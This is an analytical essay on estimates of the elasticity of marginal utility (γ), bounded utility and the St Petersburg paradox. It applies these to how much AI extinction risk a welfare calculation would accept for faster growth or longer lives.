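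Unearned income also affects the estimate of γ. In the United States as a whole it is about half as large as earnings, so a 1 per cent pay rise increases total income by less than 1 per cent. Hours that stay constant as pay rises are then compatible with a γ of 1.5, or 1.94 with the allowance for job-related spending. Chetty concludes that a γ well above 2 would contradict what economists know about work.

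His method uses the ratio of two responses that economists find hard to measure, but he points out that anything that stops people from adjusting their hours should weaken both and leave the ratio unchanged. He acknowledges that people's choices in insurance and share markets imply a much stronger dislike of risk, which he attributes to something besides falling marginal utility. If he is right, estimates from investments overstate the curvature that gives utility a ceiling.

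### Taxes, insurance and saving

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied several methods to one country. Their most precise estimate comes from income tax. They assume that the government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. With log utility, this would require everyone to pay the same share of their income. With a higher γ, the rich have to pay a larger share, because each pound matters less to them. The formula is

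γ = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

If someone pays 20 per cent of their income in tax and 30 per cent on their last pound, γ is about 1.6. The following table gives the results, along with an estimate from earlier research based on reported life satisfaction.

| Source of the estimate | γ | Standard error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax, 2000 to 2010 | 1.52 | 0.05 | Governments may not aim for equal sacrifice |
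| Income tax on average pay since 1948 | 1.57 | 0.48 | As above, and it leaves out other levels of pay |
| Consumption growth and interest rates | 1.58 | 0.21 | Many households can't borrow freely |
| Insurance against losses | 2.19 | 0.24 | The chance of a claim may change over time |
| Demand for food | 3.57 | 2.19 | The estimate is too imprecise to be useful |
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | 0.17 | People may use the answer scale differently |

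The insurance estimate comes from how much cover people buy when premiums exceed expected claims. Buyers then lose money on average, so people who buy a lot of cover must dislike risk.

Groom and Maddison combine all six estimates into one of 1.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.44 to 1.61. They give more weight to more precise estimates, and the standard errors imply that the first row gets about 85 per cent of it. But that row's standard error measures only how closely the formula fits the tax tables, and doesn't account for the possibility that governments chose those taxes for other reasons, such as keeping people in work. Without the first row, the combined estimate is 1.60, with a wider interval from 1.38 to 1.82. Both intervals exclude 1, the value the British government was using to assess public projects.

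Hypothetical questions have produced higher estimates of γ. Groom and Maddison cite a survey by Atkinson and colleagues in which the median answers implied a γ of 3 to 5 for risk and 8.8 for inequality over time. They suspect that the way the questions described the choices affected the answers.

Other reviews don't settle the value of γ. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, did a meta-analysis because γ remained considerably uncertain despite many attempts to estimate it. Hammitt (2026) argues that every method relies on strong assumptions that researchers don't always recognise, and that governments weighing gains to rich and poor people must therefore choose their weights by judgement.

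### Reported happiness and expert opinion

Surveys of happiness offer a more direct way to estimate γ. If an extra 10 per cent of income raises reported happiness by less among the rich than among the poor, γ is above one. In *The marginal utility of income*, Layard and colleagues estimated γ from six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Their estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26.

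At γ = 1.26, each doubling of income adds about 84 per cent as much utility as the one before, whereas under log utility every doubling adds the same amount. The difference is hard to see over one or two doublings, but it means that utility has a ceiling at γ = 1.26 and none under log utility.

The answer scale makes the comparison harder because someone who already rates their life at 10 out of 10 cannot report any improvement. Answers may therefore level off even if well-being does not. Layard and colleagues checked whether reported happiness understates differences in true utility, found a small bias, and lowered their combined estimate to 1.24. Such a correction can't show how much better life could become for people already at the top of the scale.

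Drupp and colleagues instead asked more than 200 experts on discounting for a value of curvature. Groom and Maddison report an average answer of 1.3 and a median of 1, so at least half of the experts chose a value of 1 or less, for which utility has no ceiling. The experts presumably know the studies above, so their answers are not independent evidence, and some may have been expressing a moral view about inequality.

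### What growth has done to health spending and working hours

Most of these estimates compare people who could buy much the same products. Economic growth also creates new products, which may keep extra money useful. A rich person in 1870 couldn't buy antibiotics or a flight to another continent. Evidence from changes over many decades is therefore more relevant to what AI-driven growth would be worth.

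One such change is the rising share of income that people spend on health. Hall and Jones argued in 2007 that this is a rational response to growth when γ is above one. Richer people gain less from extra consumption in any given year, so they buy more years of life.

A simple version of the argument uses v(c), the value of a life-year. Suppose that spending 1 per cent more on health lengthens life by ε per cent. A person who wants the highest lifetime utility should then choose

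health spending / other consumption = ε × v(c)

Suppose ε is 0.03 and v is 6. The person should then spend 18 cents on health for every dollar of other consumption, or about 15 per cent of the total. If other consumption doubles, v rises to 6.7 under log utility, and the health share should rise to about 17 per cent. With γ = 2, v rises to 13 and the health share should rise to about 28 per cent.

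A rising health share therefore fits a γ above one, but log utility also predicts a slow increase. Better medicine could produce a fast increase at any γ by raising ε, since people have more reason to spend on treatments that work. Health insurance may also encourage spending because patients don't pay the full cost. Health spending can support γ = 2 only if these causes explain little of the rise.

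Working hours have fallen over the past century as pay has risen, which also suggests that γ is above one. The speed of the decline limits how far above one it can be. Suppose people would work 0.5 per cent longer if the utility from an hour's pay rose by 1 per cent, and that pay grows by 2 per cent a year. If all their other income grows in line with their earnings, hours should change as follows:

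| γ | Yearly fall in hours | Fall over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | none | none |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 55% |

Chetty combined the historical decline in working hours with separate estimates of how people respond to pay and got a γ of at most 2, which is higher than most of his other sources gave. Adding his full allowance for job-related spending would raise that limit to about 2.6. Laws and union agreements that shortened the working day may also have caused part of the decline, in which case this method overstates γ.

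### Kaplow's puzzle

In a 2005 paper that Chetty summarises, Louis Kaplow pointed out a conflict between high values of γ and what people pay for safety. If marginal utility falls quickly, rich people lose little utility by giving up money, so they should pay far more than others to reduce their risk of death. Under Jones's formula for this effect, γ + 1/v, the value of a statistical life rises by 2.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in consumption when γ = 2. That is about twice the international estimate of its response to income and more than three times the American estimates.

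The formula can also be used to infer γ from estimates of how much the value of a statistical life rises when consumption rises by 1 per cent. An international estimate of about 1 per cent implies a γ of 0.83, and an American estimate of 0.6 per cent implies a γ of 0.43. Utility has no upper bound at either value. Even a γ of 1.5 would require the value of a statistical life to rise by about 1.7 per cent.

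A defender of higher curvature could reply that the American studies measure income badly. How much people pay for safety probably depends on their long-run income, but surveys often record a single year, which may be unusually good or bad. This makes the measured relationship weaker than the true one. If only half of the recorded differences in income were lasting, a true figure of 1.2 per cent would appear as 0.6. Poor measurement could therefore reconcile the American studies with log utility. Reconciling them with γ = 2 would require more than two-thirds of the recorded differences to be errors or temporary changes. Even then, the international figure would remain unexplained, because errors about individuals mostly cancel out in national averages.

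Another reply is to accept the low γ and, like Chetty, find a different explanation for why people avoid risk. Log utility predicts a figure of about 1.2 per cent, close to the international estimate, and agrees with his evidence on work. But v would then rise slowly, so growth alone would explain little of the increase in health spending. Assuming γ = 2 helps to explain that increase but makes it hard to explain what people pay for safety.

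### From estimates of γ to acceptable risk

The next table converts the main estimates into the largest extinction risk worth taking. It uses Jones's second model with v = 6, a discount rate of 2 per cent and ordinary growth of 2 per cent. Jones published the figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3, and the 100 per cent figure for a singularity at γ = 1. The others follow from his formulas.

| Evidence | γ | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | Acceptable risk for a singularity |
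|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours; investments (economics); median expert | about 1 | 36% | 100% |
| Reported happiness | 1.26 | 17% | 31% |
| Average expert | 1.3 | 15% | 27% |
| British estimates combined | 1.53 | 10% | 16% |
| British insurance | 2.19 | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Saving, from Havranek's meta-analysis | 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Investments (finance) | 2 to 7 | 4.9% to 0.3% | 7.1% to 0.4% |

Someone who puts the extinction risk from AI at 10 per cent should accept that risk for a singularity if they rely on the happiness surveys or the combined British estimates, and refuse it if they rely on evidence from insurance or saving. If AI brings 10 per cent growth instead, they are almost exactly at the break-even point under the combined British estimates.

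Estimates near 1 deserve serious weight because they come from two unrelated kinds of behaviour, working hours and investments. But methods that measure how much a pound matters to rich and poor people tend to give values between 1.2 and 1.6. On this evidence, γ = 2 is defensible but not particularly central, and the caps of 5 or 7 per cent that Jones calculates depend on that choice.

### Beyond the consumption that anyone has observed

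All of these estimates describe people at levels of consumption that exist today or existed in the past. A ceiling depends on what happens far above those levels. How much this matters varies with γ itself, as the following figures show for someone who consumes $40,000 a year:

| γ | Yearly consumption that brings half of the possible gain | Yearly consumption that brings 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
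| 1.25 | $640,000 | $400 million |
| 1.5 | $160,000 | $4 million |
| 2 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| 3 | $57,000 | $126,000 |

If γ is 2, most of the gain comes from consumption levels that economists can already observe, but if γ is 1.25, half of it comes from consumption above $640,000 a year. Few surveys include enough people at that level to show whether γ stays the same.

The tax method's estimate of γ can depend on how much weight the highest earners get. Groom and Maddison had data on earnings up to £1.94 million, but they weighted each earnings band by its number of taxpayers, so the highest earners had almost no influence. When they weighted every band equally, the estimate of γ fell from 1.52 to 1.27.

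Part of this fall is built into the method. Under an invented tax of 20 per cent on income up to £40,000 and 40 per cent on income above that, someone who earns £60,000 pays an average rate of about 27 per cent, and the formula gives a γ of 1.65. Someone who earns £2 million pays an average of almost 40 per cent, so their average and marginal rates are nearly equal and γ is 1.01. Any tax with a fixed top rate has this effect. Taken literally, this would mean that utility becomes logarithmic for the very rich and has no ceiling. More likely, governments choose a fixed top rate because it is simple, or because they worry that higher rates would discourage work.

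Overestimating γ at high consumption can change the cap much more than underestimating it. Suppose γ is 1.5 until people are a hundred times richer than today. If it stays at 1.5 after that, the cap in a single gamble, with no growth otherwise, is 25 per cent. If γ instead rises to 3, the cap falls only to 23.6 per cent, because people had little left to gain even with γ at 1.5. But if γ drops to 1, utility has no ceiling. A ten-billion-fold rise in consumption would then justify a 38 per cent risk, and unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

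### When γ is uncertain

Since the evidence doesn't settle γ, a careful person might give some probability to several values. Suppose they think log utility and γ = 2 are equally likely. To combine them, they can set the utility of death at zero and today's utility at 6 under both, and assume that one more dollar today adds the same utility under both. When consumption rises by a factor of G, the expected gain is

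½ × ln G + ½ × (1 − 1/G)

For a hundredfold rise in consumption, the utility gain is 2.8 units, which justifies a 31.8 per cent risk in a single gamble where the alternative is no growth. For a ten-billion-fold rise, the gain is 12 units, which justifies a 66.7 per cent risk. The second half of the formula adds at most half a unit, so almost all of the gain from very high consumption comes from the possibility that utility is logarithmic. Using the average γ of 1.5 would justify risks of only 23 per cent for a hundredfold rise and 25 per cent for a ten-billion-fold one.

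A small probability of log utility can have a large effect if the prize is big enough:

| Probability of log utility (otherwise γ = 2) | Hundredfold consumption | Ten-billion-fold consumption | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 14.6% | 16.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 18.4% | 34.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 31.8% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 100% | 43.4% | 79.3% | 100% |

Someone who is 99 per cent sure that γ is 2 should behave almost as if certain when the prize is a hundredfold rise in consumption. If the prize is unlimited consumption, the remaining 1 per cent makes the expected gain infinite and removes the cap.

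The cap can disappear even for someone who is certain that γ is above one. Suppose they consider every value between 1 and 2 equally likely. The gain from unlimited consumption is 1/(γ−1), which becomes so large near γ = 1 that its average over the whole range is infinite. If they can rule out values below 1.1, the average gain is about 2.6 units and the cap is 30 per cent. Ruling out values below 1.25 lowers the cap to 23.6 per cent. Evidence that γ is not close to one therefore limits the acceptable risk much more than evidence about whether it is 2 or 3.

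The same arithmetic applies when people differ in γ. If half of a population has log utility and the other half has γ = 2, adding up their utilities as Jones does justifies a 31.8 per cent risk for a hundredfold rise in consumption. People with γ = 2 would be much worse off in expectation, because they would accept a risk of at most 14.2 per cent for themselves.

All of these results depend on how we match the two utility scales. A person's choices don't change if we multiply all their utilities by ten, so we can't learn from their behaviour how many units of log utility equal one unit of utility at γ = 2. Matching the scales at today's consumption seems natural because we can observe people there. It also allows log utility to reach enormous values, while utility at γ = 2 can't exceed 7.

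We could instead set death at 0 and survival with the prize at 1 under both formulas. The acceptable risk is then the average of the risks the two formulas would justify separately. For a ten-billion-fold rise in consumption it is 47 per cent instead of 66.7, and for unlimited consumption it approaches 57 per cent instead of 100. The drawback is that the exchange rate between the two scales changes with the size of the prize, so a society that used this method would value the same rise in consumption differently depending on what other prize was on offer.

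## Whether utility should have a ceiling at all

Under log utility, infinite consumption would justify any extinction risk short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing, and most people would probably agree. But their reaction is evidence against log utility only if it reflects how they value consumption, and it may reflect something else.

People may refuse the gamble because they don't believe the promise. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) suggests that intuition may be unreliable when prizes are too large to comprehend, and that it is natural to worry about being tricked. People may also refuse because they think extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, for example because it prevents future generations from existing. That would be a reason to count extinction as a larger loss, but it doesn't affect how much a rich person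 gains from another dollar.

A defender of log utility could also reply that infinite consumption is impossible. But even if physical limits kept consumption below 10^50 times today's level, someone with log utility should still accept an extinction risk of up to 95 per cent in a single gamble for that maximum.

The case for a ceiling is stronger if it doesn't depend on how people feel about extinction. The oldest such argument is about a coin game.

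### The St Petersburg game

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713. In the modern version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, and in general 2^n dollars if it happens on flip n.

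The chance that the first heads comes on flip n is 1/2^n, so each possible flip adds $1 to the average winnings. Since there is no limit to the number of flips, the average is infinite. Someone who cared only about average winnings should pay any price to play, even though they have a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less.

Gabriel Cramer proposed two solutions in 1728. One was to put a ceiling on utility, because a sensible person gets no more use from 20 million coins than from 10 million. The other was to make the value of a sum of money proportional to its square root, which is the CRRA formula with γ = 0.5. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published the logarithmic version in 1738.

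Under log utility, a prize of 2^n dollars is worth n × ln 2. Multiplying each of these values by its probability and adding them up gives 2 × ln 2, the utility of $4. A player with no other money should therefore pay at most $4. Utility only has to rise more slowly than the prizes to solve the original problem, so it doesn't need a ceiling.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that larger prizes bring the problem back. Suppose that the prize for heads on flip n is e^(2^n) dollars. The first five prizes are about $7, $55, $3,000, $8.9 million and $79 trillion. The logarithm of e^(2^n) is 2^n, so each possible flip adds 1/2^n × 2^n = 1 unit of utility, and expected utility is infinite. The next table gives the guaranteed amount that is as good as each game for a player with no other money:

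| γ | Prizes of 2^n dollars | Prizes of e^(2^n) dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.5 | $5.83 | no limit |
| 1 (log) | $4.00 | no limit |
| 2 | $3.00 | $13.83 |
| 3 | $2.65 | $10.40 |

The same method works against any utility function without a ceiling. However slowly utility rises, some prize is worth at least 2 units, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on, and a game with those prizes has infinite expected utility. If utility has a ceiling, the prizes can't keep doubling in utility. With γ = 2, the player wouldn't pay more than $14.78 for Menger's game even if every prize after the first were infinite. According to HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, Menger concluded that utility must be bounded above.

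### Whether impossible prizes matter

Menger's argument depends on prizes larger than anyone could pay. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey said that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, because they are pretending to have an unlimited bank. Levy puts the total wealth of the world at about $10^15, which the sixth prize in Menger's game exceeds. With prizes capped at that amount, Menger's game is worth only about $440 to a player with log utility.

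Log utility doesn't lead to wild gambles over amounts of wealth that exist. Levy considers a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of owning all the wealth in the world and a 99 per cent chance of being left with $1. Someone with γ = 0.5 would choose this gamble over a guaranteed $50 billion, and someone with γ just below 0.75 would choose it over a guaranteed $10 million. Someone with log utility would value it at about $1.41.

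But a limit does not keep expected utility finite if there is even a small doubt about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a reply by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson that the expected utility of playing is still infinite if the player thinks there is any chance that the bank can pay every prize. Similarly, AI would still have infinite expected utility for someone with log utility who gave infinite consumption a one-in-a-billion chance.

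Infinite expected utility causes deeper problems than a high price. Suppose someone with log utility has played Menger's game but hasn't yet looked at the prize. Every possible prize is finite, so whatever they won, they would prefer a new ticket to the same game. It seems to follow that they should pay to exchange the unopened prize for a new ticket, although both offer the same chances. Beckstead and Thomas consider this a serious objection to having no ceiling, since it violates the very plausible principle that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other.

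Choosing between adopting AI now and waiting for better safety raises a similar problem, because under log utility both options can have infinite expected utility.

Beckstead and Thomas derive a rule that could break the tie. If any chance of an infinite prize is better than every finite prize, and one further plausible principle holds, then a higher chance of the infinite prize is better than a lower one, whatever else happens. Under this rule, someone with log utility would no longer accept every risk. If waiting for better safety gave humanity a 95 per cent chance of eventually reaching the same infinite prize, that person should refuse any risk above 5 per cent today, and would have to ignore how well people lived in the meantime.

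### What the axioms require

Kenneth Arrow argued that a rational person's utility must be bounded, because St Petersburg games otherwise break the rules that justify using expected utility. One of these rules is continuity, which requires that if B is better than A but worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Suppose a gamble pays either $1 or a ticket for Menger's game. With log utility, any chance of winning the ticket makes the gamble infinitely good, so it is better than $2. With no chance of winning it, the gamble pays $1, which is worse than $2. Continuity requires that some probability of winning the ticket make the gamble exactly as good as $2. No probability does, so log utility violates continuity.

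Arrow thought utility needed a floor for the same reason. Suppose a game reduces a person's consumption to e^(−2^n) dollars if a coin first lands heads on flip n. With log utility, each possible n subtracts one unit from expected utility, so the total is minus infinity. The person would accept any guaranteed level of poverty to avoid even a tiny chance of playing.

Arrow's argument requires utility to have both a floor and a ceiling, and no single value of γ gives it both. Curvature must therefore be below one at very low consumption and, apart from borderline cases, above one at very high consumption. The adjusted curve from the discussion of poverty has this shape.

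Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms also imply that utility is bounded, as Peter Fishburn later proved. Savage assumed that a rational person can rank all conceivable acts, including those with infinitely many possible results. He had not intended to assume bounded utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also imply bounded utility, but its argument shows only that no single prize can have infinite utility. Log utility gives every finite prize a finite value. It violates the continuity axiom only if people must also rank gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, so someone who rejects such gambles as meaningless can keep both log utility and the axioms. One could instead give up continuity. The encyclopedia notes that a person offered the St Petersburg game might reasonably do so, since the axiom rules out in advance the kind of value the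 game seems to have.

Even if these arguments succeed, they don't establish how high the ceiling is. If people have log utility up to a million times today's consumption and γ = 2 beyond it, the cap on the extinction risk worth taking in a single gamble is 71 per cent instead of 14.3 per cent. Levy notes that Arrow himself argued for a γ of about 1. Getting from the axioms to a low cap also requires evidence that γ is well above 1 at consumption levels not far above today's.

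### What people with a ceiling refuse

Beckstead and Thomas describe a person on their deathbed who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. He then keeps offering new exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

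Every exchange looks like an improvement, yet the final ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that a theory of value must do at least one of the following:

- Be reckless, and give up any guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- Be timid, and sometimes reject an arbitrarily large increase in a benefit to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- Deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

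For people who maximize expected utility, having no ceiling leads to recklessness and having one leads to timidity. We can see how this works for consumption by changing the devil's offer. Suppose that each deal multiplies a person's consumption by ten but carries a 0.1 per cent chance of immediate death. With Jones's valuation of life, people would accept the following number of deals:

| γ | Deals accepted | Total risk of death |
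|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all of them | approaches 100% |
| 1 (log) | 997 | 63% |
| 1.1 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1% |

Someone with log utility stops eventually because each deal adds the same 2.3 units of utility while the life they are risking becomes more valuable. The devil could keep them going forever by squaring their consumption in every deal after the first, but someone with γ = 2 would still stop after three deals.

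The person with γ = 2 refuses the fourth deal, which would raise their consumption from $40 million a year to $400 million at a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. That refusal isn't obviously foolish. It would be harder to defend if the prize were ten times as many years of life.

A ceiling also leads to strange choices when nobody's life is at stake. Suppose a coin toss gives someone with γ = 2 either a thousand times their present consumption or no change. They can replace the thousandfold prize with unlimited consumption if they accept a small loss when the coin lands the other way. If they now consume $40,000 a year, they should refuse any loss of more than about $40 a year. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example in which a person prefers a chance of 10^10 years of happy life to an equal chance of 10^80 years, to avoid one extra second of misery if the coin lands the wrong way. They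 regard this as implausibly cautious.

They also argue that a person who is unsure whether utility has a ceiling should act as if it has none. If the person applies expected utility to this uncertainty too, and always prefers an option that is better under every theory they find possible, their overall utility must be a weighted sum of the utilities in those theories. If one of these has no ceiling, the sum has none either, however small that theory's weight. The 1 per cent probability of log utility that removed the cap in the earlier calculation would therefore remove it under any fixed exchange rate between the two utility scales. To keep the cap, a person must be certain that utility is bounded or reject this way of handling uncertainty. Some philosophers do the latter, preferring to follow whichever theory they find most likely.

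### Whether the ceiling assumes its conclusion

Readers who discussed Jones's working paper online also objected that the mathematics only restates an opinion, since someone who sees little value in extremely good futures won't risk much to reach them.

The cap follows from the ceiling in a few lines of algebra, but assuming a ceiling doesn't beg the question if there is independent evidence for it. Economists estimated γ from data on taxes, insurance and working hours, without considering extinction. If they had found that γ was 2 at every level of consumption, people who wanted to gamble on AI would have had to accept the cap or find a fault elsewhere in the model.

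The model also has consequences that are hard to guess from the claim that extremely good futures have limited value. Growth of 10 per cent a year would provide two-thirds of the benefit of infinite consumption at γ = 2, and caring more about future generations would reduce the risk worth taking for a singularity.

The objection is stronger when γ is close to one, because choosing a constant γ then means assuming how much consumption beyond anyone's experience is worth. Log utility assumes, also without evidence, that doubling a person's consumption from $40 trillion a year to $80 trillion improves their life as much as doubling it from $40,000 to $80,000.

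Readers who imagine wonderful futures may also have more than consumption in mind. If so, they can accept a γ above one and still reject the conclusion that such futures add little value.

### Consumption, wellbeing and the value of the world

A γ above one implies that the utility a person gets from a year's consumption has a ceiling. This is easy to confuse with the larger claims that a person's whole wellbeing has a ceiling and that the value of the world does.

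A person's wellbeing also depends on health, friendship and how long they live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Robert Aumann suggested that the prizes in a St Petersburg game could be religious, aesthetic or emotional experiences, such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain, rather than goods. In the CRRA formula, the constant ū includes everything apart from consumption that makes life good. With γ = 2, if AI raised ū from 7 to 8 by improving life in other ways, that would add as much utility as unlimited consumption, and ū has no upper limit in the formula.

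A longer life also adds to wellbeing. If each year is worth at most 7 units, a life of 100 years is worth at most 700 and a life of 1,000 years at most 7,000. The philosopher Bernard Williams is known for the view that extra years eventually lose their value, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt it. γ has no bearing on this question.

The value of the world depends on how many people live as well as how well they live. Jones adds up everyone's utility at every date, so social welfare in his model has no ceiling even when each person's utility does. With γ = 2, total welfare after a singularity, per person alive today, is 350 units at an effective discount rate of 2 per cent, 7,000 at 0.1 per cent and 70,000 at 0.01 per cent.

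The same planner can therefore accept a much higher extinction risk for more lives than for more consumption. With γ = 2, the planner would refuse a 15 per cent risk of extinction even for unlimited consumption. But if AI allowed ten times as many people to live at today's standard, and the planner counted each new life as fully as an existing one, it would accept a risk of up to 90 per cent.

Putting a ceiling on the value of the world would avoid this, but it has more serious drawbacks than a ceiling on the utility of consumption. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. In a second version, 99 per cent of winning tickets save 10,000 lives and the other 1 per cent save 999, which seems clearly better. The third version saves 100,000 lives or, in the same rare cases, 998. After a thousand such steps, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving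 10^1003 lives and saves nobody otherwise. Someone who thinks the value of saving lives has a ceiling may have to prefer the first version to the last, although every step seemed to be an improvement.

If the world's value had a ceiling, the importance of helping people here could also depend on events in distant galaxies. Enough good lives there might have brought the world so close to the ceiling that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe. A γ above one doesn't have this consequence, because it caps each person's utility separately. In Jones's model, the value of raising a poor person's consumption is the same however many other people are rich.

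These differences limit what we can conclude about γ from the St Petersburg game. If the game shows that utility must be bounded, the bound applies to everything a person values. A planner who adds up utilities without limit could face the same game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and its expected value would be infinite even with γ above one. Someone who accepts that infinite value can't consistently use the paradox to argue for a ceiling on the utility of consumption.

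Cramer's reason for a ceiling avoids this problem because it is specifically about money. He thought a fortune of 10 million coins could satisfy every reasonable desire, so another 10 million would add nothing. Whether he was right depends on what very rich people can still gain from consuming more, not on how many lives a world contains.

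## Benefits and dangers that do not pass through consumption

The ceiling on the utility of consumption doesn't limit how many years a person lives, how many people there are, or whether humanity survives dangers other than AI. If AI improved any of these, the acceptable risk could be far above the caps calculated so far. Society may also be able to wait for safer AI or pay for it, which would give it reason to refuse risks that the caps would allow.

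### Longer lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10 per cent a year might also find cures for cancer and heart disease. Jones represents this by cutting yearly mortality from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the break-even risks. Jones published all of them except those in the third column, which follow from his formula.

| γ | 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 2% growth, mortality halved | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
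|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, nearly all of the acceptable risk comes from longer lives. Halving mortality justifies an extinction risk of about 25 per cent even without extra growth, and curvature hardly affects that figure. In this model, the weight on future utility falls by 2 per cent a year, and half of that is due to deaths. When mortality halves, the weight falls by only 1.5 per cent a year. A constant utility of u per year then adds up to u/0.015 over all future time instead of u/0.02, which is a third more. Raising total utility by a third justifies an extinction risk of up to one in four, whatever γ and v are.

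Jones explains the result by saying that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If AI added a 0.4 per cent yearly risk of extinction and cut ordinary mortality by 0.5 percentage points, each person's chance of dying in a given year would fall from 1 to 0.9 per cent. A person who cared only about staying alive would accept that trade even if AI brought no growth.

Doubling life expectancy is a large assumption, but much smaller gains also matter. If AI cut mortality only from 1 to 0.9 per cent, the break-even risk for 10 per cent growth at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 9.7 per cent.

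The comparison also depends on what medicine would achieve without AI, just as the value of faster growth depends on ordinary growth. If mortality would halve in 30 years without AI, the 29.0 per cent falls to about 15 per cent. If only AI could deliver the cures but needed 20 years to do so, the figure falls from 29.0 per cent to about 23 per cent.

### Longer lives and larger populations

People who give the future more weight should accept less extinction risk for a singularity that leaves mortality unchanged, but Jones finds that they should accept more if AI also lengthens lives. He lowers the discount rate so that the weight on future utility falls by 0.55 per cent a year without AI and by 0.05 per cent with it. The break-even risk for a singularity is then 91.2 per cent at γ = 2 and 91.0 per cent at γ = 3, compared with 3.1 and 0.9 per cent when mortality doesn't change.

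Population growth accounts for most of this. The model keeps births at a fixed share of the population, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. If births are 1 per cent of the population a year, the population stays constant without AI and grows by 0.5 per cent a year with it. Half of the discounted welfare in the AI future then comes more than 1,386 years from now, when there are over 8 trillion people, more than a thousand times as many as today.

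Jones recognises the concern and offers a second example to show that it is "not important". In it, the number of births each year is fixed, everyone lives twice as long, and nobody discounts the future. The population doubles and then stays constant, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. That is still a huge risk, but it is far below 91 per cent, and even a low discount rate reduces it further. The next table shows how the break-even risk for a singularity with halved mortality at γ = 2 depends on assumptions about births. The first row is from the working paper, and the others are calculated with the same inputs and a birth rate of 1 per cent today.

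| Assumption | Ordinary discounting | Low discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Births stay a fixed share of the population | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| The number of births each year stays as it is today | 22.6% | 34.3% |
| Only people now alive count | 23.8% | 36.5% |

Under low discounting, longer lives therefore justify an extinction risk of about a third, and the rest of the 91 per cent risk depends on an ever-growing population.

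AI could also increase the population directly, for instance by making children cheaper to raise. In the model with a constant population today, a 2 per cent discount rate and γ = 2, the break-even risk of a singularity is 7.1 per cent if AI adds no population growth and 54 per cent if it adds 1 per cent growth. Each percentage point of growth raises the break-even risk by 46 points. At 2 per cent, population growth fully offsets the discounting, so total welfare is infinite even though each person's utility is bounded, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

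These figures depend on counting each additional life at full value. A planner could apply diminishing returns to population as well, for example by valuing it at its square root. Population growth of 1 per cent would then justify a risk of 30 per cent instead of 54. Someone who sees no value in creating extra people would still accept a risk of only 7.1 per cent. Evidence on γ does not help to decide among these three ways of valuing extra lives.

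### The interests of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

He assumes the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine might keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 per cent a year, which would give a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Launching it increases expected lifespan if (1 − risk) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so the break-even risk is 97 per cent.

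The figure is so high because the calculation gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. With Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3 per cent, the same calculation gives 44 per cent. Both figures also assume that AI will end ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the remaining 40 years of life, the break-even risk without discounting would be 33 per cent.

Better lives raise the break-even risk further. With γ = 2 and v = 6, unlimited consumption can raise the utility of a year from 6 to at most 7, an improvement of a sixth. That lifts the break-even risk for 20 extra years from 33 to 43 per cent. Bostrom also considers lives that become twice as good, which would lift it to 67 per cent. At γ = 2, most of that improvement would have to come from something other than consumption, such as better health.

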